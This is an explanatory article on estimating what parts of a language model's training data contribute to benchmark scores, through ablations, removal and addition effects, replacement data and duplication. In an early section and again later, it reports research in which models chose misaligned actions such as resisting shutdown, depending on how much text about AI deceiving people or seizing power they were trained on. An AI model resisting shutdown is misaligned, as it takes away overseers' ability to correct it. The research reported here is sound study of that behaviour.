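# Estimating how much each part of the training data contributes to benchmark performance

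## What is being estimated: subsets, scores and training runs

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Most of what it can do comes from its training data, which for a current model means trillions of words of web pages, books, computer code and academic papers. Researchers want to know how much each of these kinds of text adds to the model's performance. The standard method is an *ablation*, in which they train a model with some part of the data left out and compare it with a model trained with that part included. The difference between the two models' test scores is an estimate of what that part contributed.

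The method fits in a sentence. Most of the trouble lies in working out what the resulting number measures.

### Who wants the number

Developers want these estimates because they have to decide what data to train on. For years they decided largely by habit. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compiled the make-up of well-known older models and shows little agreement among them. GPT-3's data was 82% web text and 16% books, half of PaLM's was dialogue, and BERT's was only Wikipedia and books, with no web scrape. Developers rarely documented why they chose their data or what effect the choice had, so Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models to test some of the common choices. Practice is more systematic now. The company Reflection, whose *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model, tests every proposed change to the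 data on a series of smaller models before applying it to the large one.

Rights-holders have a different reason. In November 2026 a committee of the Australian parliament recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid when AI companies train on their work. Bansal's *AI is learning from creators’ work* (2026) notes that the committee did not explain how a payment mechanism would work. Norway already has a mechanism in the *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) between Kopinor, a licensing organisation, and the National Library of Norway. The agreement sets a payment of 45 million kroner for 2026 and cites a Norwegian study, Mímir, as having established the "substantial value" of protected text for training.

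Safety researchers want to trace a model's behaviour back to its source in the training data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) asks which kind of data leads to the final model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested one candidate, online writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. They trained models with and without text about AI, then gave them scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned (resisting shutdown, for example). The model trained on the ordinary data picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained without the AI text. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tests individual examples, removing the bad advice that seems most or least responsible for a model's misbehaviour and comparing the result with removing examples at random.

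### From text to a trained model

Training starts from a network whose *parameters*, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, have random values. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them through the network in batches. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm measures how far off the predictions were, shifts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more likely, and moves on to the next batch. Training Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens took a little under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips.

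A *subset* is one named category of the training text, such as books, code or one language, which the researcher keeps or drops as a whole. The *full mixture* contains every subset. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that web pages supplied 76.1% of the training tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.9%, mathematical web pages 2.6%, papers from a preprint server 0.9%, and Wikipedia together with Wikibooks 0.04%. Beam's mixture is much more technical, with 35.5% code, 23.9% science and mathematics, and 35% English web pages.

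Developers set these shares deliberately. The Olmo team had only 137 billion tokens of code and repeated them about three times to reach 409 billion. Saying that a model was trained on code therefore doesn't specify how much code there was or how often each page was repeated.

A subset's share of the tokens is also a poor guide to its contribution. In another of their runs, Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, amounting to about 1% of the training data, and the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. Inspecting the finished model doesn't reveal a subset's contribution either, because text from every subset changes the same parameters, and no separate group of them comes from the books, for example.

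### Benchmarks and seeds

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage right. GSM8K, for example, contains school mathematics word problems. On many benchmarks, blind guessing scores above zero, such as 25% on four-option multiple choice. Developers seldom rely on a single benchmark. The Olmo team assembled 43 tasks and averaged them within groups such as mathematics and code, because changes to the data are normally meant to affect a whole ability rather than a single test. A benchmark can also measure a tendency, as with the misaligned choices above, and a lower score may then be better.

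Benchmark scores depend partly on random choices made in every training run, including the initial parameter values and the order of the training text. A number called the *seed* determines these choices. Two runs with the same recipe and data but different seeds end with different parameters and generally somewhat different scores.

For that reason the quantity to estimate is an average. Write S for a combination of subsets. Then **v(S)** is the expected benchmark score of a model trained on S, averaged over seeds. In symbols, if Y(S, r) is the score from the run with seed r, then

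v(S) = E[Y(S, r)],

where E stands for the average over r. One training run gives one draw of Y, and v(S) itself is never on display. It also belongs to a particular benchmark and a particular recipe (the size of the network, the length of training and so on). Change either and there is a new v, which may rank the subsets differently.

*GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) sets up the problem in nearly the same way. It defines the true value of a set of training examples as the prediction error on a target task of a model retrained on that set. It treats any method that uses less compute than retraining as an attempt to predict that result.

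### A comparison with a model nobody deploys

The contribution of a part of the training data is always a comparison between a model trained with it and an otherwise identical model trained without it. Reflection released a Beam trained on code, for example, so measuring what code contributed requires a second Beam that never had any. That model does not exist until someone pays to train it, and Reflection has no commercial reason to do so. Still, researchers can run the training again, unlike a doctor who wonders how a patient would have fared without a drug.

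For example, *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents a training dataset built mostly from permissively licensed text, compares a model trained on the full mixture with one trained without the web subset and one trained without the subset called Instructions. On GSM8K, the full model scored 0.47, the model without web text scored 0.41, and the model without Instructions scored 0.03.

The large apparent effect of instruction data may be partly or entirely due to mathematics, because the Instructions subset also includes the mathematics part of the dataset, and GSM8K is a mathematics test. Removing the subset removed both, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of learning to follow instructions from the effect of having seen worked mathematics. Researchers choose how to divide the data, and that choice determines which effects they can estimate. The Olmo team, for its own purposes, divided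 its web text by 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, which makes 480 subsets.

Fine borders are expensive. Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, describe a data mixture as a list of ones and zeros, one entry for each part of the data, in or out. An ablation study is then a choice of which lists to train on and what to test. With n subsets there are 2 × 2 × ... × 2 = 2^n possible lists:

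- 3 subsets give 8 combinations.
- 22 subsets, the number of sources in a widely used public dataset called the Pile, give 4,194,304.
- 480 subsets give a number with 145 digits.

Each training run by Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that rate, training a model on every combination of just eight subsets would take about 5.1 million chip-hours, with one seed each. Almost nobody does this; published studies train a handful of the possible models and draw conclusions from those.

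### Three subsets, eight models

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the training data has three subsets, web pages (W), books (B) and code (C), and someone has trained enough models on each combination to know v(S) exactly. The benchmark is four-option multiple choice, so an untrained model scores 25.

| Subsets in the training data | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 25 |
| W | 45 |
| B | 43 |
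| C | 31 |
| W, B | 47 |
| W, C | 50 |
| B, C | 48 |
| W, B, C | 52 |

The model scores 45 when trained on web pages alone and 43 when trained on books alone, but only 47 when trained on both. Most of what it can learn from books for this benchmark, it can also learn from the web. Such overlap is plausible in real text, since both sources are largely ordinary prose about the same world, and the web contains many extracts, summaries and reviews of books.

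The estimated contribution of books depends on how one measures it. A publisher would point to the table's row for books alone, while a developer who already has the web data would point to the row for web and books and offer less for the books. Both would be reading the table correctly. One can remove a subset from the full mixture, add it to a smaller one, or average its effect over combinations, as the Shapley and Banzhaf values from game theory do.

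### From a difference to a contribution

People who cite an ablation usually want to say something short, such as "books add two points". The argument behind a sentence like that has four premises:

1. The two models differ only in the subset.
2. The difference between their scores is larger than chance would produce.
3. The difference does not depend on which other subsets are present.
4. The difference holds at the scale, and on the abilities, that matter to whoever is asking.

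*Conclusion:* the subset contributes that much.

Keeping everything else the same is hard. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a study of Portuguese language models, comes fairly close by training separate 1.5-billion-parameter models on four mixtures with the same architecture and training settings. But when a subset is removed, either the model trains on less text or other text has to replace it. Tice and colleagues replaced it by repeating some of the text they had kept, so their filtered model trained on 500 billion tokens, of which only 453.5 billion were distinct. Its training data therefore had more repetition than the unfiltered model's, as well as less discussion of AI.

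It is easy to underestimate the effect of chance when models are expensive to train and there is only one of each. Reflection judges a change by the ratio of the compute the old recipe would have needed to match the new result to the compute the new recipe used. The team found that this ratio had to change by more than 5% before they could rule out noise from seeds and sampling. The error bars that Tice and colleagues give for their 45% and 31% reflect eight variations of the prompt, not repeated training with new seeds. The 14-point gap is probably too large for seeds to explain, but those error bars can't confirm that.

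As for the other subsets, the invented table already contradicts that premise, and there is good reason to expect that real data will too. Min and colleagues argue that near-duplicate examples bring diminishing returns while varied ones complement each other, so adding up separate scores for each piece of data gives a wrong estimate of their combined effect. The size of the error depends on the data, and it might be small for two subsets with little in common.

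The last premise matters most in practice, because most ablations use small models while researchers are mostly interested in large ones. Reflection saw little signal in models with fewer than half a billion active parameters (those used for any one token). The Olmo team notes that small models tend to score at chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice benchmarks, so a subset that would help a large model can look worthless in a small one.

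The choice of questions can matter as much as the size of the model. When Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly, misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on the questions those documents had been written around. On a separate set of questions drawn from textbooks, the rate was 40% with or without the extra documents. After they trained the models further to turn them into assistants, the model given the extra documents was less misaligned on the first set of questions than the one trained on ordinary data.

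## Removing one subset, or adding one

The invented table has eight rows, and a researcher who can fill in only two or three has to choose which. Published studies mostly rely on three comparisons, and people tend to describe the results of all three as what a subset "contributes".

The *removal effect*, which many papers call leave-one-out, is the score of the full mixture minus the score without the subset. It suits a developer who already has the data and wants to know how much losing part of it would lower the score. The *addition effect* is the score of a stated starting mixture plus the subset, minus the score of the starting mixture alone. It suits a developer deciding whether to buy or collect new data. In an *only-one* design, researchers train a model on the subset alone and compare its score with that of the full mixture to test whether the subset is enough.

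Removal and addition are the same subtraction with different surroundings. For a subset i and a combination S that lacks it, write

Δᵢ(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

If S is everything else in the full mixture, this is the removal effect. If S is whatever the developer already has, it is an addition effect. If S is empty, it is the only-one score minus the score of an untrained model. For the invented data:

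| Subset | Removal effect | Addition effect, starting from nothing | Score alone (full mixture: 52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 52 − 48 = 4 | 45 − 25 = 20 | 45 |
| Books | 52 − 50 = 2 | 43 − 25 = 18 | 43 |
| Code | 52 − 47 = 5 | 31 − 25 = 6 | 31 |
| Sum | 11 | 44 | |

Code has the largest effect when removed and the smallest when added to nothing. Its effect stays at 5 or 6 points whichever other subsets are present, while the effects of web pages and books vary because each can substitute for the other. Removing web pages alone lowers the score by 4 points, and removing books alone lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves a model trained only on code, which scores 31, a loss of 21 points.

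Adding books raises the benchmark score by 18 points when there is no other training data, by 17 when the existing data is code, and by 2 when it is web pages. The effect of adding a subset is therefore close to meaningless unless the starting mixture is also reported.

The full mixture beats the untrained model by 27 points, but neither column sums to 27. To get that total, one has to add the subsets in some order and count the gain at each step. Adding web pages, then books, then code gives 20 + 2 + 5. The removal effect is a subset's gain when it is added last, and the addition effect from nothing is its gain when it is added first. If having more of the other data never increases a subset's gain, the gain at each step lies between these two values, so the removal effects sum to at most the total gain and the addition effects to at least the total gain. Here the removal effects sum to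 11 and the addition effects to 44.

The losses from removing each subset separately can also sum to more than the gain from training on all of them. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four types of task that another copy of the same model invented. Training on all four raised the average score from 37.7 to 43.1, a gain of 5.4 points. Leaving out one type at a time lowered the score by 1.7 points for planning, 1.9 for writing, 1.6 for summarisation and 3.1 for long-form questions. These losses sum to 8.3 points, which exceeds the 5.4-point gain. Kwan and colleagues conclude that the benefits of the task types compound when combined. Consistent with this, the gap between the full mixture and the best mixture with one type left out widened over training, from 0.24 to 1.55 points.

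Chance could also produce the same excess. All four removal effects are calculated from the same full-mixture score, so if that score is one point too high by chance, the sum of the removal effects is four points too high, while the total gain is only one point too high. Lowering the score by one point would reduce the sum of the removal effects to 4.3 and the total gain to 4.4.

### Which starting mixture?

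Developers often test new data by addition, because they already have a partly trained model to add it to. *Olmo 3* describes a test that mixes 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text and uses the mix for a short final stretch of training. The comparison model gets 10 billion tokens of web text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's small-scale tests draw half the data from the previous large run's mixture and half from the new source.

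The two teams add datasets to different base data. A dataset of mathematics problems might help a lot when added to plain web text but much less when added to a mixture already heavy on science and mathematics. The Olmo team also ran separate "integration tests", with 100 billion tokens each, to see how candidate sources performed together. These tests would be less necessary if the effects of individual sources could simply be added together.

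*Tucano 2 Cool* gives a small example with Portuguese models. A model trained only on educational text scored 37.7% on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and one trained on equal parts educational and synthetic text scored 39.0%. Both were trained on about 46 billion tokens, so the synthetic text replaced educational text rather than adding to it.

### Removing domains from the Pile

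In a 2023 study, Longpre and colleagues grouped the Pile's 22 sources into nine domains. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all nine, then nine more, each missing a different domain. (The rest of their 28 models tested the age of the data and various filters.) They trained every model further on one question-answering dataset, to teach it the task, and tested it on 27 such datasets sorted by subject, although the methods section counts 30 in the collections they drew on. They did one run per model.

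The table gives part of the results, as changes relative to the model trained on everything. A minus sign means that removal hurt.

| Domain removed | Share of the data | Academic questions | Biomedical questions | Web questions | Average, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 27% | −5.9 | −4.6 | −6.2 | −4.8 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | +1.2 | −1.2 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
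| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −1.5 | −5.8 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| Academic | 13% | +2.2 | −0.9 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Legal | 9% | +0.8 | +0.4 | −2.9 | −0.6 |
| Books | 7% | −1.6 | 0.0 | −6.3 | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 7% | +0.6 | −1.0 | −4.1 | −1.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | +0.9 | +0.2 | −5.3 | −0.3 |
| Social | 1% | +3.5 | +0.1 | −3.7 | +0.4 |

Oddly, removing Common Crawl hurt performance on academic questions more than removing any other subset, while removing the academic papers seems to have helped. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the web and books already cover many academic topics, so removing the academic domain does not remove the academic information. The web and books subsets in the invented table overlap in the same way.

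The labels probably explain some of it too. The "academic" questions come largely from school science tests and other exams, but the "academic" text is mostly preprints in mathematics, physics, computer science and philosophy, which are less useful than the web for a school science exam. PubMed matches the biomedical questions more closely, and removing it lowered the biomedical score more than removing Common Crawl, which is nearly twice the size.

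Some of the differences in the table are probably noise. The social domain is 1% of the data, mainly subtitles, chat logs and emails, and it is hard to believe that removing it raises the academic score by 3.5 and lowers the web score by 3.7. All nine removals lowered the web score, as would happen if the single full-mixture model did well on those questions by chance. The finding about Common Crawl is more reliable, because it was the only domain whose removal lowered the score in all seven categories of question. The +2.2 for removing academic papers is better read as no visible loss than as a gain.

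However, Common Crawl alone doesn't seem to be enough. *Meta-rater* (2025), which presents a method for selecting training documents by quality, includes a test that selected documents only from Common Crawl. Performance fell in all three task categories, most of all in commonsense reasoning.

### What later removal studies added

Common Crawl was also the largest domain in the Pile, so its removal effect might reflect bulk rather than content. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, took bulk out of the comparison by drawing tokens from each of their datasets with equal probability and never repeating an example. They then left out seven datasets, one at a time. Instead of a benchmark score they used *loss*, which measures how improbable a model finds a piece of text (lower is better). For dataset j the removal effect is

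ΔL(j) = E[ℓ(z; θ₋ⱼ) − ℓ(z; θ)],

where z is a piece of test text, ℓ is the loss on it, θ is the model trained on everything and θ₋ⱼ is the model trained without j. Since a high loss is bad, the subtraction goes the other way round, and a positive value still means that the dataset helped.

Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, did the most harm to performance on code, mathematics and general knowledge. General web text therefore seems to matter even when the subsets are used in equal amounts. But the general-knowledge test set includes text from FineWeb-Edu, which gave models trained on similar pages an advantage there. Although the code and mathematics test sets contain no FineWeb-Edu text, the researchers used the FineWeb-Edu classifier, a program that rates how educational a page is, to help select the texts for all three sets.

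The experiment by Zhao and colleagues also showed effects across subjects. Removing a dataset of computer code hurt performance in mathematics more than removing a dataset of mathematical web pages hurt performance in code, which they had not expected. *Typhoon T1* (2025), a report on a Thai reasoning model, describes a similar effect at a later stage of training. Removing the coding examples from the fine-tuning data lowered the score on every benchmark, including those unrelated to code.

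Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed text by owner rather than by subject. Many publishers now use a file on their websites, robots.txt, to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Fan and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on a full web dataset, a second on the same dataset without the sites that had opted out by January 2025 (8% of the tokens), and a third with 1,158 news publishers also removed (about 4% more). Their average scores on ten general-knowledge benchmarks were 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6.

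The slight rise after the first removal comes from one benchmark, WinoGrande, which jumped from 52.2 to 57.5. It offers two options per question, so both scores are near chance. The other nine fell by 0.3 on average. This loss is very small partly because much of the newspaper's reporting remained in the training data after its website was removed. The share of documents that had a passage of 50 consecutive words in common with New York Times pages fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, mostly because other sites had republished the articles.

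A near-zero removal effect here means only that these models would perform about as well without the publishers' own copies. Measuring the effect of the journalism itself would require finding and removing the reprints too, and ideally the pages that retell the same facts in other words.

Fan and colleagues also ran an addition test. They took a model trained only on permitted text and continued training it, with or without the blocked material from one field. Adding the blocked medical sites made a noticeable difference to the model's medical knowledge. Specialist text seems harder to replace than news, as with PubMed in the Pile.

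### Eight domains of preference data

Few studies test both removing a subset and using only that subset. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does both for an unusual ability. The researchers compute the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept such as bread, add it to a model's activity while the model is working, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The score is the rate of "yes" answers when there was an injection minus the rate when there was none, so a model that says yes at random scores zero.

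They started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo that scored −11.5 because it reported injected thoughts more often when there were none than when there were some. They then trained it with direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on pairs from all eight domains of the preference data raised the score to +14.4. Each removal effect in the table is 14.4 minus the score after training without that domain.

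| Domain | Score without it | Removal effect | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 8.3 | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| NLP (language-processing) tasks | 11.1 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Safety | 11.5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Instruction following | 11.6 | 2.8 | 10.5 |
| Science | 11.9 | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Mathematics | 12.7 | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| General | 13.1 | 1.3 | 11.9 |
| Code | 14.2 | 0.2 | 8.3 |

The domains' contributions overlap heavily. Training on all eight domains gained 25.9 points over the starting model. The effects of removing each domain sum to 20.8 points, while the gains from training on each domain alone sum to 164.4. Removing code had almost no effect, but training on code alone raised the model's score from −11.5 to +8.3, about three quarters of the full gain.

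The common factor across the domains is probably the format. Shuffling the labels, so that the "preferred" answer was the rejected one half the time, reduced the score to 0.6, and ordinary training on the preferred answers alone left it at −13.5. Most of the effect seems to come from the contrast between a better and a worse answer, which every domain provides.

The caption of the paper's table reads "No single domain is necessary or sufficient", but according to the main text, "every data domain is sufficient and none is necessary". They disagree about what counts as sufficient. If any score above zero is enough, all eight domains are sufficient, though chance might explain the lowest score, 3.8 for safety. If a domain has to match the full set's score of 14.4, multilingual data is sufficient alone, at 14.9, and most of the others fall clearly short. No threshold makes the caption right,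 because multilingual data alone meets every threshold that all eight domains together meet.

Whether a domain is necessary also depends on the score required. No domain is necessary for a positive score, but removing the multilingual data lowers the score by 6.1 points to 8.3, so that data is unnecessary only if 8.3 is high enough.

The results also depend on the measure. The model trained on the full set both noticed the injection and named the right concept 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the starting model and 1.6% for the model trained on mathematics alone. So the mathematics pairs were enough to teach some detection but apparently not naming.

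### Where one subset ends and another begins

All of these numbers depend on how researchers divided the data into categories. Longpre and colleagues call their partition of the Pile "subjective" and note that books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl inevitably contain some academic material. The domains in the introspection study came from an identifier attached to each prompt. A mathematics question in Thai could reasonably be labelled mathematics or multilingual, and the label determines which subset it is removed with.

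Web text usually has no labels that divide it into subsets. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) defined 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. They had a large language model label sample pages, then trained a far smaller one to imitate it across 200 billion tokens. They merged comment sections with discussion forums because the large model had trouble distinguishing them. They also put mathematics under science and technology, and cooking recipes under tutorials. Anyone using this scheme as it stands can't estimate the effect of removing mathematics, because it has no separate mathematics subset.

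Classifier mistakes cause the same problem as reprints. If the classifier puts a tenth of the medical pages under another topic, removing "medicine" leaves that tenth in, and the measured effect is likely to be too small. Automatic clustering avoids hand-drawn categories but captures some distinctions better than others. When Wettig and colleagues grouped pages by similarity, the clusters matched topics moderately well and formats hardly at all, so a study based on clusters would reveal little about tutorials as a format.

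Named sources can overlap, which makes them imperfect units to add or remove, even though everyone agrees on which file a page came from. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) pooled seven Arabic datasets, nearly all built from web crawls, and looked for near-identical documents. Keeping one copy of each cut the pool from 300.9 billion tokens to 177.8 billion. A collection of PDFs kept 98.5% of its documents, and the widely used FineWeb-2 kept 56%. These percentages only approximate how much of each dataset is unique, because the procedure keeps the first copy it processes, so the order of processing affects which dataset keeps a shared document. The method also finds only near-copies, so two differently worded articles about the same election count as separate, although a model may learn much the same facts from either.

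The duplicated text was also good training data. A model trained only on documents that appeared in at least two of the datasets scored 0.161, compared with 0.154 for the best single dataset. Alrashed and Orabona argue that several teams had in effect endorsed the same pages, since their different filters had all kept them. If so, removal effects are least informative about some of the most useful text, because dropping one dataset leaves a copy in another.

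Even without copies, the way the data is divided into subsets changes the results. Suppose someone splits the web pages in the invented example at random into two halves. A model learns much the same things from each half, so removing one might lower the score by only 0.5 points. Removing both still lowers it by 4, since removing the second half after the first lowers it by the other 3.5. A ranking by removal effect now puts books, at 2 points, above either half of the web pages, even though the data is the same. A publisher could therefore make its text look more important by having it counted in one large block with text from similar publishers.

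Splitting the web subset in two doesn't change the removal effects of books and code if the mixture is fixed. But it may change every removal effect in a design like Zhao and colleagues', which gives every dataset an equal share of the training tokens. Three subsets with a third each become four with a quarter each, so the web's share rises from a third to a half, which changes the full mixture.

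### Two identical subsets

In the extreme case, two archives, D₁ and D₂, hold exactly the same articles. Suppose they are the only training data, and a model trained on neither scores 25, while a model trained on either one or both scores 45.

The removal effect of D₁ is 45 − 45 = 0, and so is that of D₂. In practice the effects would only be near zero, because a model with both archives is trained on each article twice and may learn a little more from the repetition. Adding either archive without the other raises the score by 20 points. The removal effects sum to 0 and the addition effects sum to 40, while the two archives together add 20 points. Averaging over combinations would give each archive 10 points. That may be a fair way to split a payment, but no single comparison would show a 10-point difference.

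All of these numbers are correct. A developer who holds both archives can delete D₁ without lowering benchmark performance, but should not conclude from the two zeros that both can be deleted. Deleting D₁ raises the removal effect of D₂ from 0 to 20, so a list of removal effects goes out of date as soon as one subset on it is deleted.

The obvious remedy is to remove suspected duplicates together, which lowers the score by 20 points in this example and reveals the overlap. But this requires training more models. With nine domains, as in the Pile study, testing every pair takes 36 training runs. Testing pairs would still miss three identical archives, since removing any two leaves the third.

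## What the model trains on instead

When researchers remove a subset of the training data, they have to decide whether to replace it and with what. Suppose the full mixture has 100 billion tokens, of which 10 billion come from books. A model without the books can train on the other 90 billion tokens, or on 100 billion with other text, the *replacement data*, in place of the books. Either way, it differs from the model trained on the full mixture in more than the books, because it also trains on fewer tokens or on the replacement data. The choice can change the size of a removal effect and even its sign.

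### Training on fewer tokens

Almost any text improves a language model to some degree. So when nothing replaces a removed subset, a large subset will tend to have a larger removal effect than a small one, even if its text is no better. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) write in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that Longpre and colleagues' removals from the Pile have this problem, because the amount of data varied along with its content.

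Adding a subset on top of existing data confuses the effect of the subset with the effect of more training. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, introduced code during pretraining (the long first phase on raw text), during instruction tuning (a later, shorter phase on example requests and answers), or during both. Petty and colleagues count about 42 billion tokens for the model pretrained with code and about 26.5 billion for the text-only model of the same size. An advantage for the model with code could come from the code or from nearly 60% more training.

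A third model can separate the two explanations. It trains on the full mixture minus 10 billion tokens chosen at random, from books and everything else alike. Then:

- The full mixture's score minus the score after random removal is the cost of training on less text.
- The score after random removal minus the score without books is the extra cost of losing books in particular.

The two differences sum to the removal effect. If books are only as useful as the rest of the data, the extra drop is zero, however much the score fell overall. Subsets of the same size can share a control, so each size requires only one more training run.

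Petty and colleagues used a similar control when adding data. They started with 132 billion tokens of web text and added varying amounts of code, up to half of the data, for a maximum total of 264 billion tokens. For each mixture, they also trained a model on the same total number of tokens of web text alone. The models were small, with 374 million parameters, but they trained each code mixture with five seeds.

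In one test, models translated English sentences into logical formulas, and some of the sentences put familiar phrases in unfamiliar positions. On these harder sentences, the models trained with code did at least as well as text-only models trained for just as long, so the benefit did not come only from more tokens. When the task was turning active sentences into passive ones, the text-only models did better on the harder cases.

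### The removal effect at a fixed budget

Now suppose the number of training tokens stays the same, and the rest of the mixture grows in proportion to fill the gap. We can then derive what the removal effect measures.

Let wᵢ be subset i's share of the tokens, so that all the shares sum to 1. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the score with respect to that share. If gᵢ is 20, then adding text from subset i equal to 1% of the budget raises the score by about 0.2 points. The weighted mean of the gradients is

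ḡ = Σ wⱼgⱼ.

Removing subset i costs about wᵢgᵢ. The other shares have to sum to 1 again, so each wⱼ grows to wⱼ/(1 − wᵢ), an increase of wⱼ × wᵢ/(1 − wᵢ). Together, these increases raise the score by about

wᵢ/(1 − wᵢ) × (ḡ − wᵢgᵢ),

because ḡ − wᵢgᵢ is the sum of wⱼgⱼ over the other subsets. The removal effect is the cost minus this gain:

wᵢgᵢ − wᵢ/(1 − wᵢ) × (ḡ − wᵢgᵢ) = **wᵢ/(1 − wᵢ) × (gᵢ − ḡ)**.

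The removal effect depends only on the difference gᵢ − ḡ, so it is zero for a subset of average usefulness. Adding the same amount to every gradient would not change the effect. A fixed-budget experiment can show whether a subset is more useful than the text that replaced it, but not how useful the subset is on its own.

The effects also can't all be positive. Multiplying each one by (1 − wᵢ) gives wᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ), and these terms sum to zero by the definition of ḡ, so if removing one subset lowers performance, removing some other subset must raise it. wᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ) is the extra drop in performance measured by the random-removal control, so the two designs nearly agree for small subsets, where 1 − wᵢ is close to 1.

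For example, suppose that ḡ is 20 and that books and news each make up 10% of the data:

| Subset | Gradient | Removal effect, nothing in its place | Removal effect, rest scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 38 | 0.1 × 38 = 3.8 | 0.1/0.9 × (38 − 20) = 2.0 |
| News | 20 | 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 | 0.1/0.9 × (20 − 20) = 0 |

Including news raises benchmark performance by 2 points if the developer would otherwise train on less text, but makes no difference if the developer has plenty of average text to use instead.

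The approximation treats each gradient as constant, which is reasonable only for small changes. In the example, the other 80% of the data must have an average gradient of 17.75 to bring the mean to 20. The formula then gives that 80% a removal effect of 0.8/0.2 × (17.75 − 20) = −9. It therefore predicts that a model trained only on books and news, with five times as much of each, would score 9 points higher than one trained on the full mixture. But the gradients would fall long before that point, because another book adds less when the model has already trained on many.

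With diminishing returns of this kind, the true effect of removing a subset is at least as large as the formula's value. The difference matters most when the mixture is well tuned. At the best possible shares, moving a little of the budget from one subset to another doesn't improve the score, so all the gradients are equal and the formula gives zero for every subset. But no other mixture is better, so removing a whole subset can't raise the score, and the true effects can all be positive. Every removal can therefore hurt in a sound fixed-budget study, and this may just mean that the developers chose their mixture well.

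### When the replacement is more of the same

The derivation also assumes that there is more of the other text to use. Often there isn't, and the model has to train on the same text again. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an average of 2.3 passes over code, 2.1 over science and mathematics, and 1.5 over English web pages. Removing the code, which is 35.5% of the tokens, and scaling up the rest would multiply the other figures by 1/(1 − 0.355), or 1.55, giving 3.3 passes over science and mathematics and 2.3 over English web pages. If these extra passes help less than fresh text would, part of the removal effect of code comes from repeating the other data.

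Small-scale tests can hide the harm from repeating data. A trial on 1% of Beam's tokens would need only 84 billion tokens of code and could use each one only once. Reflection therefore shrinks the available data in the same proportion, which would leave about 36 billion distinct tokens of code and still require 2.3 passes over them.

Repetition can even change whether removing data helps or hurts. Reflection sorted English web pages into 20 quality tiers of equal size, kept only the top few, and repeated them to fill a fixed budget. Keeping three tiers worked best at the smallest scale, and keeping six worked best at the largest scales tested. Replacing tiers four to six with more passes over the top three therefore helped the smallest models and hurt the largest. For Beam, Reflection kept nine tiers.

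Sometimes the subset under test is the one that has to be repeated. *Tucano 2 Cool* seems to have made about five passes over its synthetic set to match the token budget of its other mixtures. Such a test estimates the value of five passes, which is probably lower per token than the value of one.

Reflection tests a new source by drawing half of a test mixture from it. This raises the same problem, because a small source has to repeat many times to fill its half. The new source also displaces half of the standard mixture. Compared with a model trained only on the standard mixture, the first-order effect is 0.5 × (g − ḡ), where g is the new source's gradient and ḡ is the standard mixture's mean gradient. The large share makes a difference easier to detect, but a specialised source that would help at 2% of the data may look useless at 50%.

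### Code in place of text

Researchers have studied replacement most carefully for code. Petty and colleagues tested both adding code to a fixed amount of web text and replacing text with code while keeping the total at 132 billion tokens. In the replacement series, code made up as much as 90% of the mixture.

For the harder sentences in the translation test, the fitted line rose by 14.7 points from no code to all code when code replaced text, and by 16.5 points when code was added to the text. The similar slopes are a little misleading because they are per share of code rather than per token. At 50% code, the replacement series had 66 billion tokens of code and the addition series had 132 billion.

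More code lowered scores on several tests of language and general knowledge in both series. The loss of text can't fully explain this, because scores also fell when the amount of text was constant. On arithmetic, scores in the displacement series peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall. The loss of text may have caused this later fall, but the series with constant text can't be used to check, because it stopped at 50% code.

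In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) also held the total amount of training data constant. They trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the data and text making up the rest. They measured reasoning with 11 benchmarks, such as sentence completion and common-sense questions, and world knowledge with two sets of factual questions.

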